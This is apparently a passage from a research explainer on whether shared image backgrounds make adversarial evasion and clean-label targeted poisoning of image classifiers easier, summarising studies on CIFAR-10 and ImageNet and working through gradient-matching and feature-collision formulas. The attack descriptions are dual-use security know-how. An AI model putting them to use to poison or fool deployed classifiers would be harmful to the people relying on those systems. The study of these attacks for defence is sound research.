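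Their other comparison gave the opposite result. Training on more varied images raised a ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy from 76.1% to 80.3%, but the model then lost 28 points instead of 19 when a centred object covering a quarter of the picture moved to a new background. Its higher starting accuracy explains only some of the larger loss, because it ended up slightly below the standard model on the new backgrounds, and ten points below when the object was also in the corner. The gain in accuracy came entirely from images with the right background, except with the smallest centred objects, where the improved model did better on both kinds of background.

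It therefore matters how a model became more accurate. More capacity and better data have usually raised accuracy on changed backgrounds, but a gain from another source may depend on the usual backgrounds being there. These trends concern backgrounds that nobody tuned to the model being tested. Large size is not much reassurance against an attacker. The largest EVA-CLIP model that Malik and colleagues tested still fell from 94.6% to 73.3% accuracy on backgrounds they had optimised to fool a different model, a ResNet-50.

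## Why do shared backgrounds make some pairs of classes easy to confuse?

Sky is strong evidence that an object is a plane and not a frog, but weak evidence that it is a plane and not a bird. An invented example can put numbers on the difference. Suppose a dataset contains equally many photographs of planes, birds and frogs, with these backgrounds:

| Background | Planes | Birds | Frogs |
|---|---|---|---|
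| Sky | 80% | 50% | 2% |
| Grass | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| Anything else | 10% | 10% | 28% |

Planes and birds often appear against sky, and birds and frogs often appear against grass, but planes and frogs rarely share a background. Sky is more common behind planes than behind birds. Based on how often sky appears in each class, a classifier given only a patch of sky should assign a probability of about 61% to plane, 38% to bird and 1.5% to frog.

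### Adding up the evidence

One measure of how strongly an observation favours one class over another is the log-likelihood ratio. This is the natural logarithm of how many times more often the observation occurs with the first class than with the second. Zero means that the observation does not help, and a negative number means that it points to the second class. For a sky background:

- plane over frog: ln(0.80/0.02) = ln 40 = 3.69
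- plane over bird: ln(0.80/0.50) = ln 1.6 = 0.47

Suppose also that object and background are independent given the class. In other words, someone who already knows that a picture shows a bird learns nothing more about the bird's appearance from its surroundings. The probabilities then multiply, so their logarithms add. With *o* for the object and *b* for the background,

ln [P(plane | *o*, *b*) / P(bird | *o*, *b*)] = ln [P(*o* | plane) / P(*o* | bird)] + ln [P(*b* | plane) / P(*b* | bird)].

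A difference in how common the classes are would add a third term, which is zero here.

Suppose a classifier needs odds of 1,000 to 1 before it can be confident that something in the sky is a plane. The sky favors plane over frog by 40 to 1, so the object has to favor plane by only 25 to 1. But the sky favors plane over bird by only 1.6 to 1, which leaves 625 to 1 to come from the object, so the classifier must rely almost entirely on the object to tell planes from birds.

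### A small change to the object

Suppose a plane's shape and markings give 3 units of evidence for plane over bird and 3 for plane over frog. Including the sky behind it raises the totals to 3.47 over bird and 6.69 over frog. An attacker who alters only the object has to overcome the whole total to change the decision. If each unit of change to the image removes the same amount of evidence in both comparisons, reaching frog takes almost twice as large a change as reaching bird. An attacker with a fixed perturbation budget can therefore get more planes misclassified as birds than as frogs.

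The plane's background widens its margin over the frog but not over the bird, which has the same background. Sharing a background does not make the plane itself look any more like a bird.

By the same reasoning, birds should be the easiest of the three classes to attack. A bird in the sky starts 0.47 behind plane, and a bird on grass starts 0.56 behind frog, so both of its usual backgrounds are more typical of another class.

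### A change of background

On grass, the background evidence for plane over frog is ln(0.10/0.70) = −1.95, and for plane over bird it is ln(0.10/0.40) = −1.39. Moving a plane from sky to grass therefore shifts the evidence by 5.63 towards frog but only 1.86 towards bird. Swapping backgrounds works best between classes whose backgrounds differ, which is the opposite of the pattern for small changes to the object. An attacker who can choose any background, as in the ImageNet-9 experiments, should pick one that is common behind the desired class and rare behind the true one.

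These shifts exaggerate the difference in success, however, because the decision depends on the final evidence rather than the size of the shift. On grass, a plane loses to frog if its object evidence over frog is below 1.95, and to bird if its object evidence over bird is below 1.39. These thresholds are fairly close. The plane with 3 units of object evidence would still win both comparisons, while one with 1.5 units would lose to frog. Much of the larger shift matters only for planes that already look more like frogs than planes, which should be rare.

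The two kinds of attack can also work together. After the move to grass, the plane with 3 units of object evidence leads frog by a total of only 1.05 and bird by 1.61. Frog is now the nearest wrong class, and a much smaller change to the object would be enough to make the model classify the plane as a frog.

### Where the calculation is too simple

The example describes an ideal classifier that knows the true percentages. A neural network's last layer also computes sums, scoring each class with a weighted sum of internal features. The difference between two classes' scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their predicted probabilities. But the weights need not match the true ratios, and simplicity bias may lead the network to give too much weight to a simple feature such as the sky. The internal features may also respond to the object and background together.

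The independence assumption is doubtful as well. Birds usually have their wings spread in the sky but not on grass. Suppose spread wings appear on 90% of birds in the sky, 10% of birds elsewhere, and every plane. Half of all birds then have spread wings, so the independent calculation counts the wings as ln 2 = 0.69 in favour of plane, which brings the total with the sky to 1.16. The correct total is ln(0.80/0.45) = 0.58, half as much. Adding the two separately ignores that birds in the sky are the ones that look most like planes. Because a shared background can come with a shared pose, their effects are hard to separate in real photographs.

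Colour causes a similar problem, because a tint over the whole picture changes both the object and its background. Moayeri and colleagues' theory also treats core and spurious features as separate parts of the input, and they acknowledge this limitation.

Finally, the attacker in the first calculation did not change the sky, but a standard evasion attack can alter every pixel, including the sky. A change of 8/255 per colour value will not make sky look like grass to a person, but it may well reduce the network's response to the sky, so the 3.69 units that separate plane from frog are not fixed.

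### Which CIFAR-10 classes are easiest to attack?

CIFAR-10 contains airplanes, birds and frogs, so it offers a rough check on the example. The comparison requires adversarially trained networks, because Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) found in *To be Robust or to be Fair* that an attack with a budget of 8/255 made an ordinary network misclassify every test image, leaving no difference between classes to explain.

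In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) measured robust accuracy for each class. The table gives their results as percentages for standard adversarial training and TRADES, a variant that also penalises the network when its predictions for an image and its altered copy differ.

| Class | Standard adversarial training | TRADES |
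|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 71.6 | 80.6 |
| Truck | 66.8 | 65.6 |
| Airplane | 63.8 | 67.8 |
| Ship | 63.1 | 71.8 |
| Horse | 59.5 | 66.9 |
| Frog | 57.4 | 59.3 |
| Bird | 39.1 | 37.8 |
| Dog | 38.6 | 43.9 |
| Deer | 36.7 | 40.6 |
| Cat | 25.3 | 29.4 |

Birds are much easier to attack than airplanes or frogs, but this only weakly supports the example, because birds also vary a great deal in shape, and Tian and colleagues did not measure how often each background appears behind each class. Similarity to another class also does not by itself make a class easy to attack. Automobiles and trucks look alike and presumably appear on the same roads, and the researchers found that attacks often turn one into the other, yet both are among the most robust classes in the dataset.

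The ranking of classes by robustness depends more on the dataset than on the attack or defence. Automobiles were the most robust class and cats the least robust in all twenty combinations of attack and defence tested.

Xu and colleagues explain why some classes are less robust than others without referring to backgrounds. Their adversarially trained network misclassified 82.7% of cats under attack but only 34.3% of automobiles. Adversarial training had raised its error on unaltered cats from 11.3% to 34.8%, and on unaltered automobiles from 1.8% to 6.1%. In their theory, two classes form clouds of points on either side of a boundary, and one cloud is more spread out. The attacker pushes every point towards the boundary, which has the same effect as moving the clouds closer together. To make the fewest errors overall, a linear classifier then has to move its boundary further into the more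 spread-out cloud. This makes it less accurate on that class and more accurate on the compact one.

This could explain why cats do badly, since they come in many colours and poses. Backgrounds could still play a part, because a class that appears in many settings would also form a wide cloud. But the theory concerns how varied each class is, while the sky-and-grass example concerns how much two classes have in common. A table of robustness by class is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

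*Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) links differences in robustness between classes to both the class an image comes from and the class the attack pushes it toward. *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) still describes these differences as unsatisfactory, despite several methods designed to reduce them.

### Which pairs do attacks confuse?

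A confusion matrix counts how often a classifier assigns each label to images of each class, so it can show which pairs of classes are easily confused. Tian and colleagues made such matrices for adversarially trained networks on six datasets. The matrices were roughly symmetric, so if attacks often made a network label cats as dogs, the reverse was also common. Most of the confusion was between classes with similar shapes or of the same general type. On STL-10, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10, attacks almost never made a network label a dog as a truck.

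In a test of a modified attack on TRADES, the network mislabelled 738 of the 1,000 cats in the CIFAR-10 test set. It labelled 641 of these (87%) as other animals, compared with the 56% expected if the errors had been spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. The most common wrong label was dog, given to 254 cats.

Many of these cats seem to be close to the dog class and to no other. In another test, Tian and colleagues retrained the network without any dog images and repeated the attack. Of the 200 cats that the attack had previously turned into dogs, 119 now kept the correct label because the attack could not change it to any other class within its budget. Making one class in a pair more robust can also make the other less so. When the researchers reduced the weight that TRADES gives to protecting dogs, robust accuracy fell from 43.0% to 34.1% for dogs and rose from 26.2% to 33.6% for cats.

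Frequent confusion between two classes does not show that backgrounds are responsible. Cats and dogs are both small, furry, four-legged animals, and a network would probably confuse them even on a plain grey background. They also live in the same homes, so we cannot tell from the number of confusions how much is due to the animals' appearance and how much to the setting.

Tian and colleagues list airplanes and ships among the classes that attacks tend to exchange. This pair is more suggestive of a background effect because the two objects do not look much alike, while sky and sea can both fill a small picture with blue. It is not decisive either, because both objects are large and manufactured, with long, smooth bodies.

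ImageNet has the same problem on a larger scale. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) took 19,025 photographs that seven networks all classified correctly. They altered the photographs to fool one network and examined 289,244 cases in which the altered image also fooled another. In 71% of these cases, the wrong label was already among the fooled network's top five for the unaltered photograph, which suggests that attacks of this kind mostly push an image across a nearby decision boundary.

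The wrong label also tended to be of the same general kind as the correct one. For attacked images of dogs, the wrong label was another kind of dog or a close relative, such as a wolf, 84.6% of the time. For birds, it was another bird 71.4% of the time. These groups contain many classes, which raises the figures, but a wrong label picked at random would fall in the same group only about 13% of the time for dogs and their relatives and 6% for birds. Spiders and their relatives have only nine classes, yet the wrong label stayed within that group 52.3% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a random wrong label.

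Ozbulak and colleagues grouped the classes by meaning, using the hierarchy on which ImageNet is based. Classes in the same group usually look alike and often share a setting. Dog breeds, for example, are among the classes that Fatima and colleagues found hardest to recognise from the background alone. To separate the effect of appearance from that of setting, Ozbulak and colleagues would have had to compare similar objects in different settings with different objects in similar settings.

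### Easy and hard images within a class

Two images of the same class can differ in how well their backgrounds separate them from other classes. In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) developed a method that finds such differences without background labels. They trained a linear classifier on the images' CLIP embeddings to predict which images the original network would get wrong. They then looked for captions that best matched the difference between easy and hard images.

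For a network trained on a fifth of CIFAR-10, white cats on grass were hard and brown cats were easy. Black dogs were hard, while white or brown dogs indoors were easy. Images generated to match the hard descriptions were also harder for the network. Grass is a common background for deer and horses, so the sky-and-grass example would predict that white cats on grass are hard.

But the cats' coat color changes along with the setting, and a network that had seen few white cats would find them hard to classify whatever the background. Testing it on brown cats on grass and white cats indoors would separate the two explanations, and an image generator could supply both kinds of image. Jain and colleagues also predict whether the network makes a mistake, not which wrong class it chooses, so their results cannot show whether it classified the cats on grass as deer.

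They found a clearer case in ImageNet, where a classifier's accuracy on the tench, a freshwater fish, varied with whether a person was holding it. Many fish look alike, so a classifier can use an angler's hands to tell them apart when hands appear more often with one kind than with the others. The fish are similar objects in different surroundings, the reverse of the plane and the bird.

### Changing the background and keeping the object

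Experimenters can remove the confounding by controlling the background. Tian and colleagues tried this first with MNIST, a dataset of white handwritten digits on black. They added coloured backgrounds so that some digits shared a background and others did not. For example, 2 shared a background with 3 but not with 5. They then trained a network adversarially and attacked it with a large budget of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

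Under attack, the network mistook digits for other digits with the same background, as expected from the sky-and-grass example. The backgrounds had much less influence on the same network's mistakes with unaltered images, and almost none on the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network. A developer who tests only unaltered images could therefore miss the effect.

This is good evidence that a shared background can determine which classes an attack confuses, because the researchers chose the backgrounds and kept the shapes of the digits the same. It is weaker evidence of how strong the effect is in photographs, because a planted colour appears with its digits every time, unlike real sky or grass. Sharing a background also doesn't always make classes easy to attack. In ordinary MNIST, all ten digits are on black, and adversarially trained networks still reach a robust accuracy above 95%. The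 digits differ enough in shape for the networks to tell them apart without help from the background. Tian and colleagues even suggest that the uniform background is one reason for the high score.

That idea led them to try plain backgrounds on photographs. They noticed that the CIFAR-10 cat images that best resisted attack had pure white backgrounds, so they put white behind all 1,000 test cats and attacked the images again. The table shows how many cat images received each label under attack.

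| Label given to the cat | Original background | White background |
|---|---|---|
| Cat (correct) | 262 | 403 |
| Dog | 254 | 136 |
| Frog | 139 | 116 |
| Deer | 113 | 80 |
| Bird | 82 | 72 |
| Horse | 53 | 38 |
| Airplane | 34 | 76 |
| Truck | 33 | 50 |
| Automobile | 16 | 22 |
| Ship | 14 | 7 |

Robust accuracy rose from 26.2% to 40.3%, while accuracy on unaltered cats rose only from 71.0% to 74.2%. A white background removes clutter and makes the cat's outline clearer, so part of the improvement may have nothing to do with other classes. The researchers also picked white after looking at the test images, which may inflate the result.

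On white backgrounds, the number of cats labelled as airplanes more than doubled, and more cats were labelled as trucks and automobiles. Vehicles accounted for 26% of the remaining errors, up from 13% on the original backgrounds. The errors had shifted from animals that share a setting with cats towards vehicles, which do not resemble cats at all. The white background must therefore have done more than make the cats clearer, since that alone should have made every wrong label less common. Plain, pale backgrounds are probably more common behind vehicles than behind animals in CIFAR-10, which would explain the shift, though Tian and colleagues did not check this.

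Moayeri and colleagues tested whether giving classes different backgrounds protected them from attack. In one experiment, they tinted CIFAR-10 images, usually red for the first five classes and green for the other five, and trained networks without adversarial training. The networks were more accurate under attack when the tint was a more reliable guide to the class. This gain was up to four times the gain on unaltered images. A version with brighter and darker images gave a similar result. Both versions changed the object as well as the background, so neither tests the effect of backgrounds alone.

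In their ImageNet-9 experiment, they took adversarially trained networks and trained them further on either Mixed-Same, where the backgrounds match the class, or Mixed-Rand, where every background is equally likely behind every class. All nine classes therefore share the same backgrounds in Mixed-Rand. They then attacked each network on test images of the same kind it had been further trained on. Both versions contain the same kinds of objects, so similarity between objects cannot explain a difference between their results.

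Every network was more accurate on Mixed-Same, with and without an attack, and the advantage was nearly always greater under attack. This may be partly because accuracy on unattacked images was already high and had less room to rise. Still, classes were harder to attack when their backgrounds differed, as long as the attacker could make only small changes and could not replace the background. The results are averages over all nine classes, so they do not show whether the pairs with the most distinct backgrounds gained the most.

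## Do shared backgrounds decide which targeted poisoning attacks succeed?

Clean-label targeted poisoning shifts a model's decision boundary until the model misclassifies one chosen test image, the target. If the target's true class and the class the attacker wants usually appear against the same backgrounds, the boundary may not have to move as far, so fewer poisoned images may be enough.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 have found that the success of targeted poisoning attacks differs clearly between class pairs and even more between individual images. Whether backgrounds cause any of these differences is much less clear, because the experimenters did not control for background.

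### How a poisoned image moves the boundary

Feature collision gives a poisoned image almost the same internal representation as the target, so a final layer the victim trains on that representation tends to label both images the same.

Feature collision depends on the representation staying the same. In *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020), it never succeeded against networks trained from scratch, because the victim's network learned its own representation during training.

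Gradient matching does work against such networks. The attacker would like the victim to train on the target with the wrong label, but a mislabelled image would be easy to spot. So the attacker alters *k* correctly labelled images until training on them changes the model's parameters in nearly the same way:

(1/*k*) Σ ∇ℓ(*θ*; *x̃*<sub>i</sub>, *y*<sub>p</sub>) ≈ ∇ℓ(*θ*; *x*<sub>t</sub>, *y*<sub>p</sub>).

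Here *x̃*<sub>i</sub> is an altered image, *x*<sub>t</sub> is the target, and *y*<sub>p</sub> is the poison class, which is both the true label of the altered images and the label the attacker wants for the target. The symbol ∇ denotes the gradient, the list of numbers used to adjust each parameter during training. The two sides would have to match for every set of parameters *θ* that the victim's network passes through, which nobody can guarantee. The attacker usually matches only the directions of the two gradients instead, on a network trained for the purpose.

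Huang and colleagues' own attack, MetaPoison, simulates the victim's training more directly. It runs two training steps with the current poisons, checks how those steps affect the loss on the target, and adjusts the poisons accordingly. It does this on 24 networks at different stages of training, so that the poisons do not depend on one network's state.

### Why a shared background might help

A shared background could matter for feature collision because it reduces the distance between the base image and the target. If a network represents the object and its background separately, the squared distance between the two images is the squared distance between their objects plus the squared distance between their backgrounds. Suppose the target is a plane in the sky, and birds and frogs are both 6 units from the plane. A frog on grass, whose background is 8 units from the target's, is √(6² +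 8²) = 10 units away in total. A bird in the sky, whose background is only 1 unit from the target's, is √(6² + 1²) ≈ 6.1 units away.

The bird starts almost 40% closer to the frog than the plane does, so a small change to its pixels is more likely to be enough. Any background difference left after the change would also help the victim's final layer separate the plane from the frog, and that difference is smaller for the bird.

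Gradient matching leads to a similar prediction, at least for the last layer. With a standard loss, the gradient there is the network's prediction error multiplied by its representation of the image. The cosine similarity between two of these gradients is therefore the similarity of the errors times the similarity of the representations. A matching background makes the representations more similar before the attacker has changed anything. The sky-and-grass calculation also supports this prediction, since the network's score for plane leads bird by less than it leads frog when the image shows a plane in the sky.

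There are also reasons to doubt the hypothesis. A network that cannot use the sky to tell planes from birds may give it almost no weight when separating the two, so a shared background would help the attacker little. The distance argument may not apply to newer attacks either. When Huang and colleagues plotted the internal representations of a network fine-tuned on their poisons, the poisons did not overlap with the target. In a network trained from scratch, the target moved from its own class to the poison class during training.

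### All the class pairs in CIFAR-10

Most poisoning studies test a few class pairs. Huang and colleagues ran MetaPoison on all 100 combinations of poison class and target class in CIFAR-10, mainly to check whether the two pairs used in earlier work were unusually easy. Of these, 90 are real attacks. The other ten pair a class with itself, so success only means classifying the target correctly.

To save computing time, they trained on 5,000 images (10% of the dataset) with a poison budget of 10%. This allowed 500 poisons, about as many images as one class would contain. For each pair, they attacked the first five test images of the target class and trained two networks per image.

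Every pair of classes could be poisoned. Frogs were the easiest targets and trucks the hardest. Trucks were also the least effective poisons, while cars, cats, deer, frogs and horses tied for the most effective. Dog poisons aimed at bird targets did slightly better than frog poisons aimed at airplane targets, and both pairs were about average.

The result for dogs and birds fits the hypothesis, since both often appear on the ground, whereas frogs and airplanes rarely share a setting. But the two attacks also differ in both poison class and target class. A simple model separates these influences:

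success(*p*, *t*) = *m* + *a*<sub>p</sub> + *b*<sub>t</sub> + *c*<sub>pt</sub>,

where *m* is the overall average, *a*<sub>p</sub> the strength of the poison class, *b*<sub>t</sub> the vulnerability of the target class, and *c*<sub>pt</sub> whatever is peculiar to the pair. The hypothesis is about *c*<sub>pt</sub>. It predicts that birds should be better poison for planes than one would expect from how well birds work in general and how easy planes are to poison in general.

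Huang and colleagues' comments on individual classes concern *a*<sub>p</sub> and *b*<sub>t</sub>, and they do not suggest that backgrounds matter. Cars and trucks presumably appear on the same roads, yet cars are among the strongest poisons and trucks are the weakest. The five strongest classes have no obvious setting in common.

A moderate pair effect would also be hard to detect in this study. The ten networks for each pair involve only five target images, so their results aren't independent. Even if they were, a success rate of 50% would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points. The study used the same five images for every poison class, so a class could look easy to poison because its first five test images happened to be easy.

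Huang and colleagues used poisoned frog images to target each of the first 20 airplanes in the test set, training at least 12 networks per airplane. Success varied so much between airplanes that they consider the choice of target image more important than the choice of class pair.

Two of their other experiments suggest that the attacker does not need a poison class with a matching background. In one, they spread a total poison budget of 10% evenly over all ten classes and tried to give target birds each of the nine wrong labels in turn. On average, the chosen label received 40–50% of the predictions, although most of the poisons came from other classes. Matching backgrounds may still help, since the researchers did not compare poisons with different backgrounds.

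The other experiment used poisoned birds to push a target bird out of its own class, and poisoned airplanes to do the same to a target airplane. The attack succeeded in 100% of cases for birds and 95% for airplanes. It did not specify a wrong label, so the target could move to whichever class was nearest. If shared backgrounds determined that class, many airplanes should have been misclassified as birds or ships. Instead, the wrong labels were spread over several classes without a clear majority. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because a poisoning budget of 10% may have disrupted the whole class rather than moved a single image over the nearest boundary.

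### What makes one image easier to poison than another?

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Samples Are Equal*, studied these differences on a much larger scale. (This is a different group from the Xu and colleagues who studied robustness and fairness.) They trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and used gradient matching to poison 500 images, or 1% of the training set. From each class they chose 100 test images as targets, 50 that clean networks found easy to classify and 50 that they found hard. They tried to get each target misclassified as each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with eight training runs per wrong class, for a total of 72,000 runs.

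To rank the images, they used a measure called ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA):

EPA = (1/*MN*) Σ<sub>m</sub> Σ<sub>n</sub> **1**{*f*<sub>m,n</sub>(*x*<sub>t</sub>) = *y*<sub>t</sub>}.

The indicator **1**{…} equals 1 if network *m* predicts the target's true label *y*<sub>t</sub> after pass *n* through the clean training data, and 0 otherwise. With 100 networks and 40 passes, EPA is the share of 4,000 predictions that are correct. An image has a high EPA if networks classify it correctly early in training and continue to do so.

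On average, the attack succeeded much less often on high-EPA images than on low-EPA ones. The gap was relatively small for cats and dogs, the two classes that clean networks classified least accurately. Among three cars that Xu and colleagues chose as examples, the attack succeeded in 22.22% of attempts on the car with an EPA of 0.9988, 90.28% on the one with 0.6775, and 98.61% on the one with 0.0275.

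Each of these percentages is out of 72 attempts, so the attack on the third car failed only once, and each of the nine poison classes worked in at least seven of its eight runs. The choice of poison class therefore made almost no difference for this car, whatever its background. It could have mattered a great deal for the first car, where 16 of the 72 attempts succeeded.

A clean network's final confidence in the true label is a poor substitute for EPA, because a developer who looks only at the finished model could miss vulnerable images. Xu and colleagues tried to make networks misclassify planes as birds, using two groups of planes that clean networks classified with an average confidence above 99.8%. The attack succeeded in 46.8% of attempts on the group with an average EPA of 0.996 and in 90.5% on the group with an average EPA of 0.925.

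More poison only partly made up for the difference. In a test on ten images of each kind, attacks on low-EPA images succeeded 70% of the time with 0.1% poison. Attacks on high-EPA images needed 1.5% poison, fifteen times as much, to reach the same rate, and succeeded only 72.5% of the time with 5% poison.

A target's background could also affect its EPA, which the original hypothesis leaves out. A plane parked on grass has an unusual background for its class, so networks may learn it late and forget it easily. That would make it easy to poison, even if the attacker chose a class that never appears on grass. Xu and colleagues did not examine the backgrounds of their images, but a simple first check would be to sort existing targets by background and compare their EPA.

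### Does the poison class matter?

EPA does not depend on the label the attacker wants, so it cannot explain differences between pairs. Xu and colleagues introduced two further measures for that purpose. The poisoning distance, here called *d*, is the smallest step size that makes a clean network give the target the wrong label after one training step on the target with that label:

*d* = min{*η* > 0 : *f*(*x*<sub>t</sub>; *w*<sub>c</sub> − *η* · *g*) = *y*<sub>p</sub>}, with *g* = ∇ℓ(*w*<sub>c</sub>; *x*<sub>t</sub>, *y*<sub>p</sub>).

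Here *w*<sub>c</sub> denotes the clean network's parameters. The value *d* is a step size, not a distance as its name suggests. The parameters move by *d* times the length of *g*, so two targets with the same *d* can require parameter changes of different sizes.

The other measure, *τ*, is a lower bound on the poison budget. Suppose training is to end at parameters *w*<sub>p</sub> that misclassify the target. The clean images still pull the network away from *w*<sub>p</sub>, and the poisons have to cancel that pull. Each poison can only pull so hard, which gives a minimum share of the training data:

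*τ* = max{⟨*w*<sub>p</sub>, *g*(*D*<sub>c</sub>)⟩ / *K*, 0}.

The angle brackets denote an inner product, *g*(*D*<sub>c</sub>) is the average gradient of the clean data *D*<sub>c</sub> at *w*<sub>p</sub>, and *K* is a constant that depends only on the number of classes. Xu and colleagues take *w*<sub>p</sub> from the calculation of *d*. A budget below *τ* should be too small to hold the network at the parameters *w*<sub>p</sub>, but a larger one may still fail. The original theorem also applied to linear models with two classes, and they extend the formula to neural networks.

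Of the two measures, *τ* tests the hypothesis more directly, because the hypothesis is about how much poison a pair needs. For each target class, the table compares the poison classes with the lowest and highest average success. It excludes cases in which a clean network already misclassified the target as the attacker wanted.

| Target class | Success, hardest / easiest poison class (%) | *d*, hardest / easiest | *τ*, hardest / easiest (% of training data) |
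|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 57 / 74 | 0.119 / 0.105 | 0.237 / 0.190 |
| Bird | 60 / 84 | 0.114 / 0.097 | 0.237 / 0.140 |
| Ship | 67 / 93 | 0.119 / 0.085 | 0.336 / 0.232 |
| Horse | 69 / 87 | 0.106 / 0.137 | 0.081 / 0.123 |
| Truck | 80 / 95 | 0.125 / 0.106 | 0.130 / 0.058 |
| Car | 83 / 90 | 0.124 / 0.112 | 0.171 / 0.097 |
| Frog | 83 / 98 | 0.137 / 0.112 | 0.197 / 0.158 |
| Deer | 86 / 99 | 0.123 / 0.092 | 0.221 / 0.117 |
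| Dog | 91 / 98 | 0.115 / 0.102 | 0.095 / 0.246 |
| Cat | 92 / 99 | 0.093 / 0.095 | 0.049 / 0.043 |

Success rates differ by 7 to 26 percentage points between the easiest and hardest poison classes. The gaps are widest for ships and birds, as one would expect if blue backgrounds made planes, birds and ships especially easy to turn into one another, but Xu and colleagues do not name the easiest and hardest poison classes in this comparison. The gaps may also be wide simply because ships and birds are harder to poison. For cats, attacks succeed 92% of the time even with the hardest poison class, so the gap cannot exceed 8 points.

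For plane targets, the success rate is 17 points higher with the easiest poison class than with the hardest. That gap is a rough upper limit on the average advantage of the sky that planes share with birds, at least with 500 poisons, unless some other property of birds cancels the advantage. With fewer poisons the advantage might be larger, because fewer attacks would succeed regardless of the pair. For dogs, the gap between high-EPA and low-EPA images grew from under 3 points to 40 when Xu and colleagues reduced the budget from 1% to 0.1%. A gap between poison classes might widen in the same way.

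The target classes rank differently for poisoning than for evasion. In Tian and colleagues' evasion experiments, birds were much easier to attack than frogs, as the sky-and-grass example would predict. Here birds were harder to poison than frogs, and frogs were also the easiest targets for MetaPoison. A class that shares backgrounds with many others is therefore not always easy to poison, even if small changes to its images easily fool a trained model.

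### How well do the measures work?

For most classes in the table, *d* and *τ* are lower for the easiest poison class, as expected. But *d* is slightly higher for cats, *τ* is higher for dogs, and both are higher for horses. Xu and colleagues attribute the exceptions for cats and dogs to the small difference in attack success between their poison classes. That explanation does not work for horses, where the difference is 18 points.

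Individual images also vary a lot around these averages. For planes, *d* has a standard deviation of about 0.04 with the hardest poison class, although the averages for the hardest and easiest classes differ by only 0.014. For *τ*, the standard deviation is larger than the average in most rows. Xu and colleagues also compared pairs of poison classes for the same image and found that *d* followed the difference in success, but they plotted averages over many comparisons, which can make a weak relationship look strong.

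In the 2025 version of the paper, Xu and colleagues reported that EPA could predict poisoning difficulty on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, based on four easy and four hard images from one class. In the later revision, they write that EPA is much less predictive on this dataset. They suggest that the classes are more varied and harder to separate, which makes predictions less stable during clean training. The weaker result is unfortunate because a shared background ought to matter most when classes are hard to separate.

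The strongest hint of a pair effect comes from a different experiment, in which Xu and colleagues took a network trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and trained only its last layer on CIFAR-10. They chose targets that the clean network always classified correctly by the end of training. Feature collision succeeded on 1.2% of the high-EPA images and 28.4% of the low-EPA ones. Bullseye polytope, a related attack that surrounds the target with several poisons in the network's representation, succeeded on 49.8% and 94.7%, respectively.

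The attacks tended to work when the clean network already gave the attacker's label relatively high confidence. For feature collision, that confidence averaged 14.2% before successful attacks and 1.2% before failed ones. For bullseye polytope, the figures were 4.3% and 0.1%.

A shared background could make it plausible, since a patch of sky should raise a network's confidence in both plane and bird. But a plane with a bird-like outline would have the same effect. The network probably also tends to put more confidence in wrong labels in general when an image has low EPA. Finding out how much of the 14.2% comes from the background would require replacing it and measuring the confidence again.

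### When the target's background changes

These attacks assume that the attacker knows the exact image the victim will classify. In practice, an attacker who wants a model to misclassify a particular car will not know where or from what angle somebody will photograph it. If the poison depends on the background of the known photograph, a new background should make it fail.

In *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested whether poisons still work after such changes. They first gave the attacker one photograph of a car, then tested the poisoned model on photographs of the car taken from all around it. Ordinary gradient matching worked mainly when the new photograph was taken from an angle close to that of the original.

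Part of the problem is the strength of the gradient. A poison has a correct label, so the network makes only a small error on it and its gradient is short. Even if the gradient points in the right direction, it may be too weak to overcome the clean images. Chen and colleagues therefore match length as well as direction by minimising

‖*g*<sub>p</sub> − *g*<sub>t</sub>‖² · (1 − cos(*g*<sub>p</sub>, *g*<sub>t</sub>)),

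where *g*<sub>p</sub> is the average gradient of the poisons and *g*<sub>t</sub> that of the known photographs of the target with the wrong label. They also prove, for a single training step, that a longer gradient in the same direction has a stronger effect on other photographs of the object, provided that the gradients of those photographs are close enough to *g*<sub>t</sub>. A change of background should therefore be harmless to the attack if it hardly changes the target's gradient. A network that relies heavily on the background would presumably show a larger change.

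In the main experiment, the attacker had ten photographs of each car and altered 1% of CIFAR-10. On the remaining photographs, the new attack succeeded 90.13% of the time against a ResNet-18, compared with 82.40% for an attack that matched direction alone. Across four network designs, the average improvement was 19.49 percentage points. The photographs differed a lot in viewpoint but only moderately in background.

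Chen and colleagues then photographed five kinds of object (a cup, a computer mouse, a tripod, a laptop and a keyboard) in two scenes, varying the viewpoint and lighting. They altered 0.5% of a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The attack succeeded on 54.92% of the photographs. Without poisoning, none of them received the attacker's label.

This shows that one set of poisons can work against an object in more than one setting. But the attacker had ten photographs from each scene and could have tuned the poisons to both, so the result doesn't establish that they would work against a new background. Viewpoint and lighting also changed with the background, so the failures have several possible causes. A more direct test would give the attacker photographs from only one scene and test the poisons in the other, with viewpoint and lighting fixed.

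Artificial variation did not replace real photographs. The attack became less successful when the researchers applied random crops and flips to the known photographs while making the poisons. They conclude that such edits do not imitate physical changes well. Pasting the object onto many different backgrounds might work better, since the object's background will change in practice.

### Poisoning a whole subgroup

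An attacker may want the model to misclassify a whole group of images instead of one object. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) describe two ways to choose the group. FeatureMatch selects every example with a certain annotation, and ClusterMatch finds groups automatically. The researchers measure success over the whole group, including test examples the attacker has never seen.

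If the backgrounds were labelled, an attacker could use those labels as the annotations for FeatureMatch and select, for example, all birds photographed over water. ClusterMatch might find the same group without the labels, if images with similar backgrounds end up close together in the data it clusters. In either case, the background would define which images the attacker wants to affect. This differs from the hypothesis, in which the background makes a single image easier to move between two classes.

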